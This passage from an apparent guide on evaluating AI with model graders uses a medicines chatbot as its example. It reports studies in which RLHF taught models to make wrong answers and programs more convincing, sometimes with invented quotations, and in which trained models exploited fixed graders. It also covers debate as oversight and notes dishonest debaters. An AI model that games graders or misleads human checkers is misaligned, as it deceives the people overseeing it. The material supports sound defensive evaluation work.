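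Neither the 31% nor the 83% can be read as the rate at which the model did something dangerous. The 83% is still a grader's score, and if the grader's errors were independent, a false-flag rate of about 3% would be enough to raise 31% to 83% with no additional harmful replies. The prompts were also milder than the label "harmful" suggests. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and only one of the ten in the political category clearly broke the policy it was meant to test.

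If a grader's errors differ between systems, equally safe systems can also appear to differ in safety. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two chatbots each give a harmful reply half the time, and the grader classifies 80% of each chatbot's replies correctly. The rates below follow from their figures.

| | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Reported success rate |
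|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Chatbot B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

Chatbot B looks 14 points less safe, although the two chatbots are equally safe and the grader is equally accurate on both. Something similar happened when researchers tested Claude 2.1. Their graders often misjudged its distinctive way of replying safely as harmful, a mistake the graders rarely made with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a grader's errors separately for each system and each attack method.

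A red team can be useful even without a success rate. If it finds one dangerous reply and a qualified person confirms it, the developer knows the failure is possible. The medicines chatbot's developer could use red-teaming to find such failures, then add the messages that caused them to a fixed set for tracking later versions.

### When people are the graders

Systems can also learn to exploit people's errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers usually train a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then train the language model to earn a high reward.

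In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to grade each answer. In the other task, the model wrote a short program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. Each task had 250 questions.

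| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The programming reward imitated the simple tests that the students tended to write, rather than coming from people directly. After training, the model's incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed the students' own tests. Its wrong answers about passages came with more convincing arguments, which sometimes included invented quotations or statistics. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless.

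Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness and had people grade the models' outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that people approved rose far less than under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than training in general, were mainly responsible for the larger rise.

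But the flaws in that reward may have been unusually severe. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code. According to their full account on ICLR Blogposts, the reward model for the passage task wasn't given the passage, so it could reward correct answers only by luck. The language model was given only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Under these conditions, a model can improve its score only by sounding more persuasive.

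Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the passage task with the Chatbot Arena reward, but supplied the full passages, used a newer model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had not improved it. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, though they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

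Their criticism doesn't change the finding that people approved more of the trained model's wrong outputs, but it does make the experiment poor evidence that ordinary RLHF would produce such a model. The readers were also weak graders. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which few people can read in three minutes, and the readers were wrong more than 40% of the time even on the model's outputs from before training. A pharmacist who labels the medicines chatbot's replies after training needs enough time to look things up, because the chatbot may have learned to produce replies that pass a quick check.

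### Training against a grader that stays the same

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how quickly and how far a system learns to exploit a model grader. For this single-author preprint from October, AI agents carried out all the computations under Wang's direction. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The reward was a grading model's confidence that the answer was correct. The grader saw the problem and solution but no reference answer, and it didn't change during training. Wang tested 12 pairings of the two trained models with eight grading models.

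Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but accuracy on 200 held-out problems never rose by more than four percentage points. The table shows four of the smaller model's results. The last column covers answers sampled during training. Wang set each grader's cut-off so that it initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

| Grader | Held-out answers accepted | Held-out answers correct | Wrong training answers accepted |
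|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 28% → 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 27% → 89% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 43% → 99% |

Validating the Qwen grader before training would have given a specificity of 84%. Late in training, the same grader's specificity was 53%. The Llama and the larger OLMo graders started with almost identical error rates, and AUCs of 0.84 and 0.83. But Llama ended up accepting 76% of wrong answers and OLMo 89%. A test on the untrained model's answers couldn't have predicted that difference.

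Across the 12 pairings, graders with a higher initial AUC still tended to be fooled less in the end (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger grader was also fooled less.

Wang tested whether the grader's own quality matters more than its advantage over the system it grades. Research on debate during training had suggested that exploitation gets worse when the grader is weaker than the system. In one comparison that Wang had specified in advance, the grader in the pairing with the larger advantage was fooled 3.5 times sooner, which is evidence against the size of the advantage as the explanation. But 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one grader was smaller than the model it graded, and it solved the problems about as well as that model, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems that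 clearly outperform their graders.

A control experiment used the true answer, instead of the grader, to set the reward. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the grader's reward seems to explain that model's lack of progress when the grader was used. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero, so its flat accuracy under the grader may be due to the short training run. The short run can't explain the fall to 2% with the smallest OLMo grader, because the same model finished at about 32% when the true answer set the reward.

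The answers that fooled the graders contained ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The trained model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the Qwen 7B grader accepted the answer. Among 220 such answers, 127 set the problem up wrongly and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. These answers were generally no longer than the wrong answers that the graders rejected. Searching the outputs for strange text or padding would not have revealed them.

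Wang's graders gave one-word verdicts without working through the problem, and none had more than 8 billion parameters. The training also left out a common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. Each pairing had only two to four runs, and Wang chose some of the measures after seeing early results. The figures may therefore exaggerate what would happen with a stronger grader and a more cautious training method.

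Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports a similar pattern for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on its own verdicts. The model accepted 72% of its answers before training and 94% afterwards, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning step by step. When the model could reason, its accuracy started at 84%, and the final gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 percentage points.

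A score can overstate the share of correct outputs by at most the share that are wrong, because only wrong outputs can be falsely passed. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time can therefore gain at most five percentage points from the grader's errors, though in a medical evaluation those five points may be the ones that matter.

Zhou also tested a defence in which the grader had to commit to its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The grader then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers instead of 71.9%. The defence works only if the grader can solve the problem itself and the answers can be matched exactly. It would suit a question about the maximum dose of a medicine better than one about how to advise a worried patient.

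### Building a stress set

A stress set consists of outputs with reference labels, where somebody selected the outputs, or trained a system to produce them, because they scored well with the grader. Researchers have published some stress sets, including JudgeStressTest, which was released with *A Coin Flip for Safety* and contains 971 replies on which at most one of four safety graders agreed with the human label. It is a useful first test for a new safety grader, but it consists of other graders' mistakes, so a developer also needs outputs that exploit the grader in use.

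For the medicines chatbot, the procedure could be as follows:

1. Freeze the grader. Record the model version, the prompt and the cut-off, and don't change them until the labels are in.
2. Collect replies from several sources and keep them separate: the untrained chatbot, the chatbot at different stages of training, and the chatbot's replies to red-team messages. If there is no trained version yet, generate 50 replies to each question and keep the one the grader scores highest. Zhou found that this kind of selection can inflate scores without any training.
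3. Within each source, draw some passes and some fails at random. Hand-picking the most suspicious replies would help to find faults but would make the error rates meaningless.
4. Have pharmacists label the replies without seeing the grader's verdicts or the source. For questions with an exact answer, use a stored answer key instead, and keep it out of both the grader's prompt and the training reward.
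5. Calculate the errors separately for each source, and weight the passes and fails by how common they are.
6. Use half of the set to improve the grader and keep the other half sealed. After changing the grader, train or search against the new version and label fresh outputs, because the old ones exploit errors that may no longer exist.

These invented results are for the guideline-counting grader, with 60 passes and 20 fails from each source wherever the grader failed any replies:

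| Source | Replies passed | Wrong replies among 60 passes | Wrong replies among 20 fails | Estimated share of wrong replies that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained chatbot, ordinary questions | 75% | 8 | 16 | 33% |
| Untrained chatbot, red-team messages | 90% | 21 | 14 | 82% |
| Trained chatbot, ordinary questions | 100% | 18 | No fails to label | 100% |

In the top row, wrong replies that pass make up 0.75 × 8 ÷ 60, or 10%, of all replies, and wrong replies that fail make up 0.25 × 16 ÷ 20, or 20%. The grader therefore passes one third of wrong replies. The unweighted figure, 8 out of 24, happens to be the same. In the red-team row, the unweighted figure would be 21 out of 35, or 60%, well below the correct 82%.

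The pharmacists would estimate that 30% of the trained chatbot's replies are wrong, the same as before training. With 60 labels, the 95% interval runs from about 20% to 43%, so quality could still have changed modestly in either direction. Even if the pharmacists had found no wrong replies among the 60 passes, up to about 5% of all passes could be wrong. A developer who needs to rule out rarer errors will have to label more passes.

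## Adding graders and sending hard cases to people

Suppose the stress set shows that the medicines grader passes too many wrong replies, and rewriting its prompt helps only a little. The developer could run the same grader several times and average its scores, add graders that use other models, or have a pharmacist decide the uncertain cases. These options deal with different errors. Rerunning a grader removes only the errors that vary from call to call. Graders from other model families can offset one model's biases if they don't share those biases. A pharmacist can catch an error that every model makes, but only if someone sends them the reply.

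### What averaging can remove

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, splits the variation in a set of scores by its source. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, applies it to models (p) that answer test items (i) and receive scores from raters (r). The total variance is then the sum of seven parts:

V(p) + V(i) + V(r) + V(pi) + V(pr) + V(ir) + V(pir)

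V(p) is the real difference between the chatbots, which the evaluator wants to measure. V(r) arises because some graders are stricter than others. It cancels out when the same graders score every chatbot, but it still matters to a developer who needs an absolute pass rate. V(pr) arises when a grader particularly likes one chatbot's answers. Adding graders can reduce this part, but adding test questions doesn't.

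The same reasoning applies to the score of a single reply. Let G be the variance between graders' habitual (systematic) errors, C the variance between calls, and r the correlation between two graders' habitual errors. If k graders score the reply m times each, the error variance of their mean is

G(1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k + C ÷ (km)

Suppose the graders score replies out of 20, and G and C are both 4.

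| Arrangement | Error variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One call to one grader | 4 + 4 = 8 | 2.8 points |
| Ten calls to one grader | 4 + 0.4 = 4.4 | 2.1 points |
| One call to each of four graders, independent errors | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.4 points |
| One call to each of four graders, r = 0.6 | 2.8 + 1 = 3.8 | 1.9 points |

C ÷ (km) depends only on the total number of calls, not on how the developer divides them. The next call is therefore better used on a new grader than on a repeat, if the new grader is about as accurate and makes somewhat different mistakes. But correlation between graders limits the benefit. With r at 0.6, even an unlimited number of graders would leave a variance of 2.4.

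An error that all the graders share also stays in the average. If every grader adds two points for a citation, the average will be two points too high, and the graders' close agreement will make the score look more trustworthy. The developer needs reference labels as well as the graders' scores to estimate r, because graders can agree either by being right or by making the same mistake.

### How often graders make the same mistakes

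Two calls to the same grader share its habitual error, so the correlation between their errors is G ÷ (G + C), or 0.5 in the example above. Yang and colleagues measured much higher correlations on LLMBar, the benchmark of convincing but worse answers. They sampled each model several times at a temperature of 0.7 so that its votes could differ, but the correlation was still 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models.

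With correlations this high, a majority vote adds little accuracy. If a grader is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five votes is right 94% of the time. To allow for correlation, Yang and colleagues assume that each item has its own chance of a correct vote, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s. Here p is the grader's average accuracy, ρ is the correlation, and s is 1/ρ − 1. When ρ is high, most items get either nearly all correct votes or nearly all wrong ones. With ρ at 0.7 and the grader still 80% accurate on average, the majority of five is right only 81% of the time.

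This model predicted the panels' real accuracy with a median error of 0.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 0.4 on PandaLM, another set of paired answers. Predictions that assumed independent votes were off by 7.8 and 9.3 points.

In a less helpful example from the paper, Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of LLMBar pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. A grader that is wrong more than half the time should get worse as independent votes are added, and this one would fall to about 43% with five. Yang and colleagues say correlated errors kept the gain small, but here the correlation probably kept accuracy from falling.

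Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. The models shared a prompt, and an answer that misleads one model may well mislead another. Hardy and Kim (2026) found a similar problem when they tested leading models on tasks from teaching schoolchildren. The models' behaviour correlated more closely with that of other models than with that of human experts. Combining the models, either by requiring a unanimous vote or by giving more weight to those with better benchmark results, made their judgments fit the children's learning outcomes even less well. Safety graders also agreed on the wrong verdict for many of the replies in JudgeStressTest.

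### Clinicians and model graders in Rwanda

A panel of graders can remove some errors but not others, as a study of medical answers in Rwanda shows. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, six senior doctors rated 416 question-answer pairs in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda, for about $9 a pair. The answers came from local clinicians and five language models. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, published in npj Digital Medicine, then compared model graders with the doctors on these 524 pairs and 11 criteria. The best model grader matched the doctors on four criteria, but no single grader or panel matched them on demographic bias.

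Panels did reduce the effect of changing the language, because averaging the graders offset some of their shifts. In Kinyarwanda, the scores from GPT-5 and MedGemma, Google's medical model, both moved further from the doctors', but MedGemma became more lenient and GPT-5 became harsher. On demographic bias, the graders may have been missing the same things, which averaging can't fix.

A grader can match the doctors and still be wrong, however. The doctors' odds of giving a higher rating were 2.65 times as high for answers written by humans. The corresponding figure for a model grader rating its own family's answers was 1.66 for Gemini and 1.23 for GPT-5. Some of the doctors' preference may be justified, for example if local clinicians gave advice that suited local hospitals. But a grader that matched the doctors perfectly would also reproduce any unjustified part.

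### Letting graders discuss an answer

An evaluator can let the graders read one another's reasoning and reconsider their scores, instead of averaging separate scores. A grader that has overlooked a dangerous dose might correct itself when another points it out. But it might also accept a mistake that another grader states confidently, and then the panel loses the independence that made it useful.

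Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, had one model score two answers and another criticise its verdict, for up to three rounds. They measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same, after each of four changes: swapping the answers, lengthening one, adding a claim that most people preferred one, and asking the graders to reason through the task first.

Consistency fell after the first round in all nine pairings of models and never fully recovered. When DeepSeek-V3 discussed MT-Bench answers with a copy of itself, its consistency when the answers were swapped fell from 82.1% to 71.5% after one round and was still only 71.7% after two more. Ma and colleagues conclude that discussion amplifies bias. But their measure counts every changed verdict, including those that didn't move in the direction of the bias, and their prompt encouraged the critic to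 disagree. Discussion may therefore have made the verdicts more random as well as more biased. Repeating the discussions on unchanged answers would separate the two effects.

The choice of critic made a large difference. GPT-4o-mini, working alone, kept its verdict on 79.3% of MT-Bench pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, but on 64.8% after three rounds with a copy of itself. The figure was 83.1% with a critic that Ma and colleagues had modified so that the order couldn't affect it. They also tried a "meta-judge", a model that reads several independent verdicts and chooses one or writes its own. Its consistency was usually within about two points of a single grader's, and larger pools of verdicts reduced position bias.

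Yang and colleagues reported much better results from discussion. Accuracy on LLMBar rose by as much as 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. The largest gains came from pairing a weak grader with a strong one. Qwen3-4B reached 89.7% after discussion with GLM-5.1, but this was no more accurate than using GLM-5.1 alone, which scored 90.0%. Pairs of similar ability gained between 0.5 and 5 points.

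Even those gains are uncertain. When the program couldn't read a grader's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and Yang and colleagues didn't keep the raw responses. Some of the apparent improvement may just be later rounds producing readable verdicts. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, a separate study of clinical summaries, found that single reasoning models agreed with human raters better than multi-agent workflows did. A developer who still wants graders to discuss their verdicts should record each grader's verdict beforehand, then check against human labels whether the changes were improvements.

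### Escalating uncertain verdicts

An escalation rule accepts a verdict when the grader's confidence reaches a threshold and sends the remaining cases to a more accurate person or system. It works only if the grader's confidence tends to be low when its verdict is wrong.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule of this kind with JEV, a cheap commercial grader that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no explanation. When no verdict had a probability of at least 0.9, the case went to a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though the same rule could send cases to people. Li and colleagues fixed the threshold before looking at the results below.

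| Benchmark | JEV alone | JEV with escalation | GPT-6 alone | Share escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,340 pairs | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% |
| JudgeBench, 270 pairs | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% |

The escalated cases contained 85% of JEV's errors, and the combination cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 for everything. JEV had low confidence much more often on JudgeBench, where the grader often has to work out the answer. A pharmacist's workload could grow in the same way if the chatbot's questions got harder.

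Errors that the grader makes confidently never reach the fallback. Among verdicts that JEV gave with a confidence of at least 0.9, 7.9% were wrong when the worse answer was more elaborately written, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was. On general prose with no reference text, JEV and two GPT models agreed with only 53% to 56% of the human labels, despite an average confidence above 0.9. JEV's confidence on that prose predicted its errors no better than chance, so no confidence threshold would have helped.

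Graders also differ in how many of their errors they make with high confidence. On RewardBench, 21% of JEV's errors came with a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 41% of GPT-6's and 53% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The most accurate grader may therefore not be the best one to decide what to escalate. A fallback model also can't correct an error that it shares. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was wrong on 15 of the 75 items that JEV got wrong, which is one reason to use a person when mistakes are serious.

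To set the threshold, Li and colleagues recommend running both graders on about 100 labelled items from the task in question. For each candidate threshold, the developer calculates d, the average change in accuracy compared with sending everything to the fallback, and then chooses the threshold that escalates least while meeting this condition:

d − 1.645 × s ÷ √n ≥ −0.02

Here s is the standard deviation of the change per item and n is the number of items. The condition allows for sampling error, and in their tests it cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

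The formula is too optimistic when the fallback is a pharmacist and the developer treats the pharmacist's verdicts as correct. Accepting the grader's verdict can then only reduce accuracy. With 100 labels, one wrong accepted verdict is enough to fail the condition. If no accepted verdict is wrong, s is zero and the formula allows for no uncertainty, though the true loss could still be about 3%. The developer would need about 150 labels without a wrong accepted verdict to be 95% confident that the loss is below 2%.

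Suppose the medicines grader misgrades 100 of 1,000 replies, and the rule sends 300 replies to a pharmacist, including 85 of those errors. If the pharmacist misgrades 5% of the 300, 15 errors remain among the escalated replies and 15 among the accepted ones. Now suppose training teaches the chatbot to make mistakes that the grader passes confidently, so that only 40 of the 100 errors reach the pharmacist. The other 60 are among the 700 accepted replies, and checking the escalated replies would not reveal them. The developer should therefore also send the pharmacist a random sample of accepted replies. A sample of 100 would contain about two errors in the first case and nine in the second.

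### MagicSchool's unanimous panels

MagicSchool, a company that sells AI tools to schools, had the opposite problem, with too many cases reaching people. It uses model graders, which it calls evaluators, to look for failures such as unsafe replies to students or false claims, and its analysts review the flagged cases. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how most of the flags came to be false alarms. A second model failed to confirm 94% of 140,000 flags raised over six months. One upgrade to a grading model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to investigate to establish that the products hadn't changed.

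The company's solution included "unanimous-fail" panels, which run one model repeatedly with the same rubric. A reply reaches the main review queue only if every run fails it. The program stops as soon as one run passes the reply, so most replies need only about one call, and it records split verdicts separately. The team also chose a model for each of the 21 evaluators and rewrote most of the rubrics so that replies fail only for clear and serious problems.

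On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, the evaluators originally raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 (0.6%) were correct. After the changes they raised 88, of which 43 (49%) were correct. These are the company's own figures, and the team chose the final settings using the same benchmark. Staff also read all 88 of the later flags but used fixed rules to dismiss many of the earlier ones, and those rules may have discarded some real failures.

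The panels probably account for little of the improvement. In an early test on three evaluators, going from one run to three cut the number of flags by about 40%. If false alarms had been independent between runs, almost all would have disappeared, so most must have recurred across runs. Even if panels had cut flags by 40% across the whole benchmark without losing a correct one, precision would have risen only from 0.6% to 1%. Requiring unanimity can't add correct flags, so the rise in correct flags from 24 to 43 must have come from the new rubrics and models or from the change in auditing. Rohlfs and colleagues identify the rubrics as the main cause.

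To check that the evaluators still caught serious failures, the team wrote 570 flagrant examples, and the final versions caught all of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the team had dropped any example on which people and model graders disagreed, which removed many of the cases that a model might miss. Some evaluators had only 12 examples, and catching all 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. The examples also don't measure how many moderate failures the new rule lets through.

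The right voting rule depends on whether it is worse to miss a bad reply or to flag a good one. Suppose each of three graders flags 80% of bad replies and 5% of good ones, and their errors are independent.

| A reply is flagged if | Bad replies flagged | Good replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three graders flag it | 51% | 0.01% |
| At least two flag it | 90% | 0.7% |
| Any of them flags it | 99% | 14% |

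If the graders' errors were correlated, all three rows would be closer to the single grader's 80% and 5%. MagicSchool can accept missing some failures because separate safeguards operate while students use the products, and Rohlfs and colleagues warn against using their rule for front-line moderation. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, recommends nearly the opposite for graders that approve almost everything. Majority voting helped those graders only slightly, but treating an output as suspect when even a few of them flagged it worked much better. That rule suits the medicines chatbot, because a missed interaction could injure a patient, while a false alarm takes a few minutes of a pharmacist's time.

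## Comparing one grader with debate and with a single critique

The graders in a panel all do the same job, so they can all overlook the same mistake. The developer could instead have a second model argue that the reply is wrong. Suppose the medicines grader would pass the reply about warfarin and ibuprofen because it cites a guideline. If the second model is rewarded only when the grader fails the reply, it has an incentive to point out the risk of bleeding. The grader then has to check that objection, which should be easier than noticing the danger unprompted.

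In a single critique, a model comments on the reply once, and the grader then decides. In a debate, the other side can answer an objection, and the grader (the judge) decides after both sides have argued.

### Why debate might work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Their theoretical claim draws on complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems need. They model the judge as a program limited to a modest (polynomial) amount of computation. Such a judge can settle problems in the class NP by judging answers directly, since a correct answer can come with a proof short enough to check. Watching a debate between two perfect players lets it settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most mathematicians believe is much larger.

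Debate gets its extra power from letting the opponent choose which part of the work to examine. Suppose a calculation has 1,024 steps, too many for the judge to check. The proposer states the final result and the result at step 512, and the opponent says which half contains an error. The proposer then gives the halfway result for that half, and so on. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check. A good opponent can always narrow the debate to an error if the calculation contains one, but otherwise ends up attacking a correct step and loses.

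This assumes that the opponent can find the error. A dishonest debater might give a long argument in which every step looks plausible and neither side can tell which one is false. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to show the judge a specific mistake to check. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) responded with different rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then has to challenge one of the estimates, and the debate moves to that claim. The estimator doesn't need to find the false claim. If an argument depends on 100 independent claims and the estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only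 37%. A prover that doesn't know which claim is false can't easily show that any of those estimates is wrong.

Under these rules, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. But the guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusions stay the same when the estimates are slightly wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) adds that the guarantee holds on average, not in every case, and relies on a weaker kind of equilibrium than earlier debate protocols did. In the experiments below, models argue in ordinary prose before a judge that makes mistakes, so neither proof applies directly.

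### Consultancy is the wrong baseline for this decision

A developer deciding whether to add an opponent needs to know how well the grader does without one, which means comparing debate with answer-only judging. Many experiments instead compare debate with consultancy, where one AI argues for an answer unopposed.

A persuasive consultant can make a judge less accurate. Suppose a judge grades 80% of answers correctly on its own, 70% after hearing a consultant and 78% after a debate. Debate is then 8 percentage points better than consultancy, but it is 2 points worse than using the judge as a single grader and takes more work.

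Some experiments weaken consultancy further by making the consultant defend a false answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the best-known findings in favour of debate come from comparing debate with this weaker form. In "open" consultancy, which Fabien Roger described in 2024, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to ordinary evaluation, where a chatbot chooses its own answer.

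### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

In early experiments on QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, short debates often failed to make judges more accurate than simple baselines did, according to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026).

Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success with debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The debaters could read a passage that the judges could not. When the debaters were people, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Many of the errors in consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. With AI debaters the advantage disappeared, and judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies.

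Khan and colleagues (2024) used stronger models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and found that debate helped both human judges and weaker model judges. Again, the judges couldn't see the source text. Debate helps less when judges can read the text, so part of its advantage probably comes from debaters quoting passages the judge couldn't otherwise read. The medicines grader would be in a similar position if only the opponent could search a drug database.

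*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the work to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller, and when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer directly. It could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

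### Eight comparisons with an answer-only judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on tasks where the judge sees all the information and a program can check the answer. A strong model wrote a solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons, and both then made further speeches. A weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct. No model had to argue for an answer it had not chosen, because the critic could agree and the consultant in the comparison defended its own solution.

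The May preprint covered five pairings of debater and judge, on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal rewrote in June, added three pairings on competition mathematics. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
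|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
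| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The preprint reports that debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points on three of its five pairings and made no clear difference on the other two. On the first three, debate also beat the answer-only judge by 15 to 19 points. The experiment could have missed an effect of 3 to 5 points, so debate may have produced smaller gains on the other two.

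The results for mathematics were different. The post counts gpt-oss among the pairings that debate helped there, because debate scored 6 points higher than consultancy. But debate did no better than answer-only judging, so it led consultancy only because consultancy lowered the score. For the smallest judge, full debate scored 5 points lower than answer-only judging.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first comment. In the three pairings in the preprint that improved, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second speaker helped only when that speaker was a critic. On the programming problems, using two consultants instead of one did not improve the larger judge's results and made the smaller judge's results worse.

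Compared with consultancy, debate mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions, which they did 7 to 10 points less often. The effect of a single critique on an answer-only judge was less consistent:

| Judge | Change in right solutions accepted | Change in wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | +1.8 points | −35.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash, logic | +12.3 points | −20.5 points |
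| Claude Opus 4.5, logic | +33.3 points | +8.5 points |

When grading alone, Opus 4.5 rejected too many correct solutions, and the critique mostly corrected this. Its macro-F1 rose by 14 points, but it also accepted more wrong solutions, so a developer mainly concerned about dangerous advice would not consider the change an improvement.

A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 favours judges that accept and reject in more equal numbers, which could inflate debate's scores. Elasky and colleagues replied that, compared with consultancy, debate raised plain accuracy by about 11 points on logic and 8 for the larger Qwen pair on code, but by only 2.5 for the same pair on mathematics, where macro-F1 had risen by more than 15. They also found that all five gains over consultancy remained when measured by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Evaluators can avoid this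 dispute by reporting sensitivity and specificity separately.

### A stronger judge or a simpler prompt

For the larger Qwen pair on code, Elasky and colleagues also tried a stronger judge and a simpler judging prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the solution's defence and work through its own counterexample, which seems to have led the smaller judge to reject correct solutions.

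| Judge and prompt | Answer only | One critique |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original prompt | 0.661 | 0.846 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler prompt | 0.746 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original prompt | 0.801 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler prompt | 0.788 | 0.846 |

The score with a critique barely changed, while the answer-only score rose by up to 14 points. An experiment with a weak or badly prompted judge will therefore exaggerate the benefit of debate. The gain of full debate over consultancy also fell, from 14 points to 7 with the simpler prompt, 3 with the stronger judge, and 2 with both. The 2-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

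The critique was still a good use of the larger model here. The smaller judge scored 0.846 when it read a critique from the 122B model, while the 122B model scored 0.801 when it judged alone. The simpler prompt doesn't help every judge. It lowered all of the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because more of its verdicts came back in an unreadable format.

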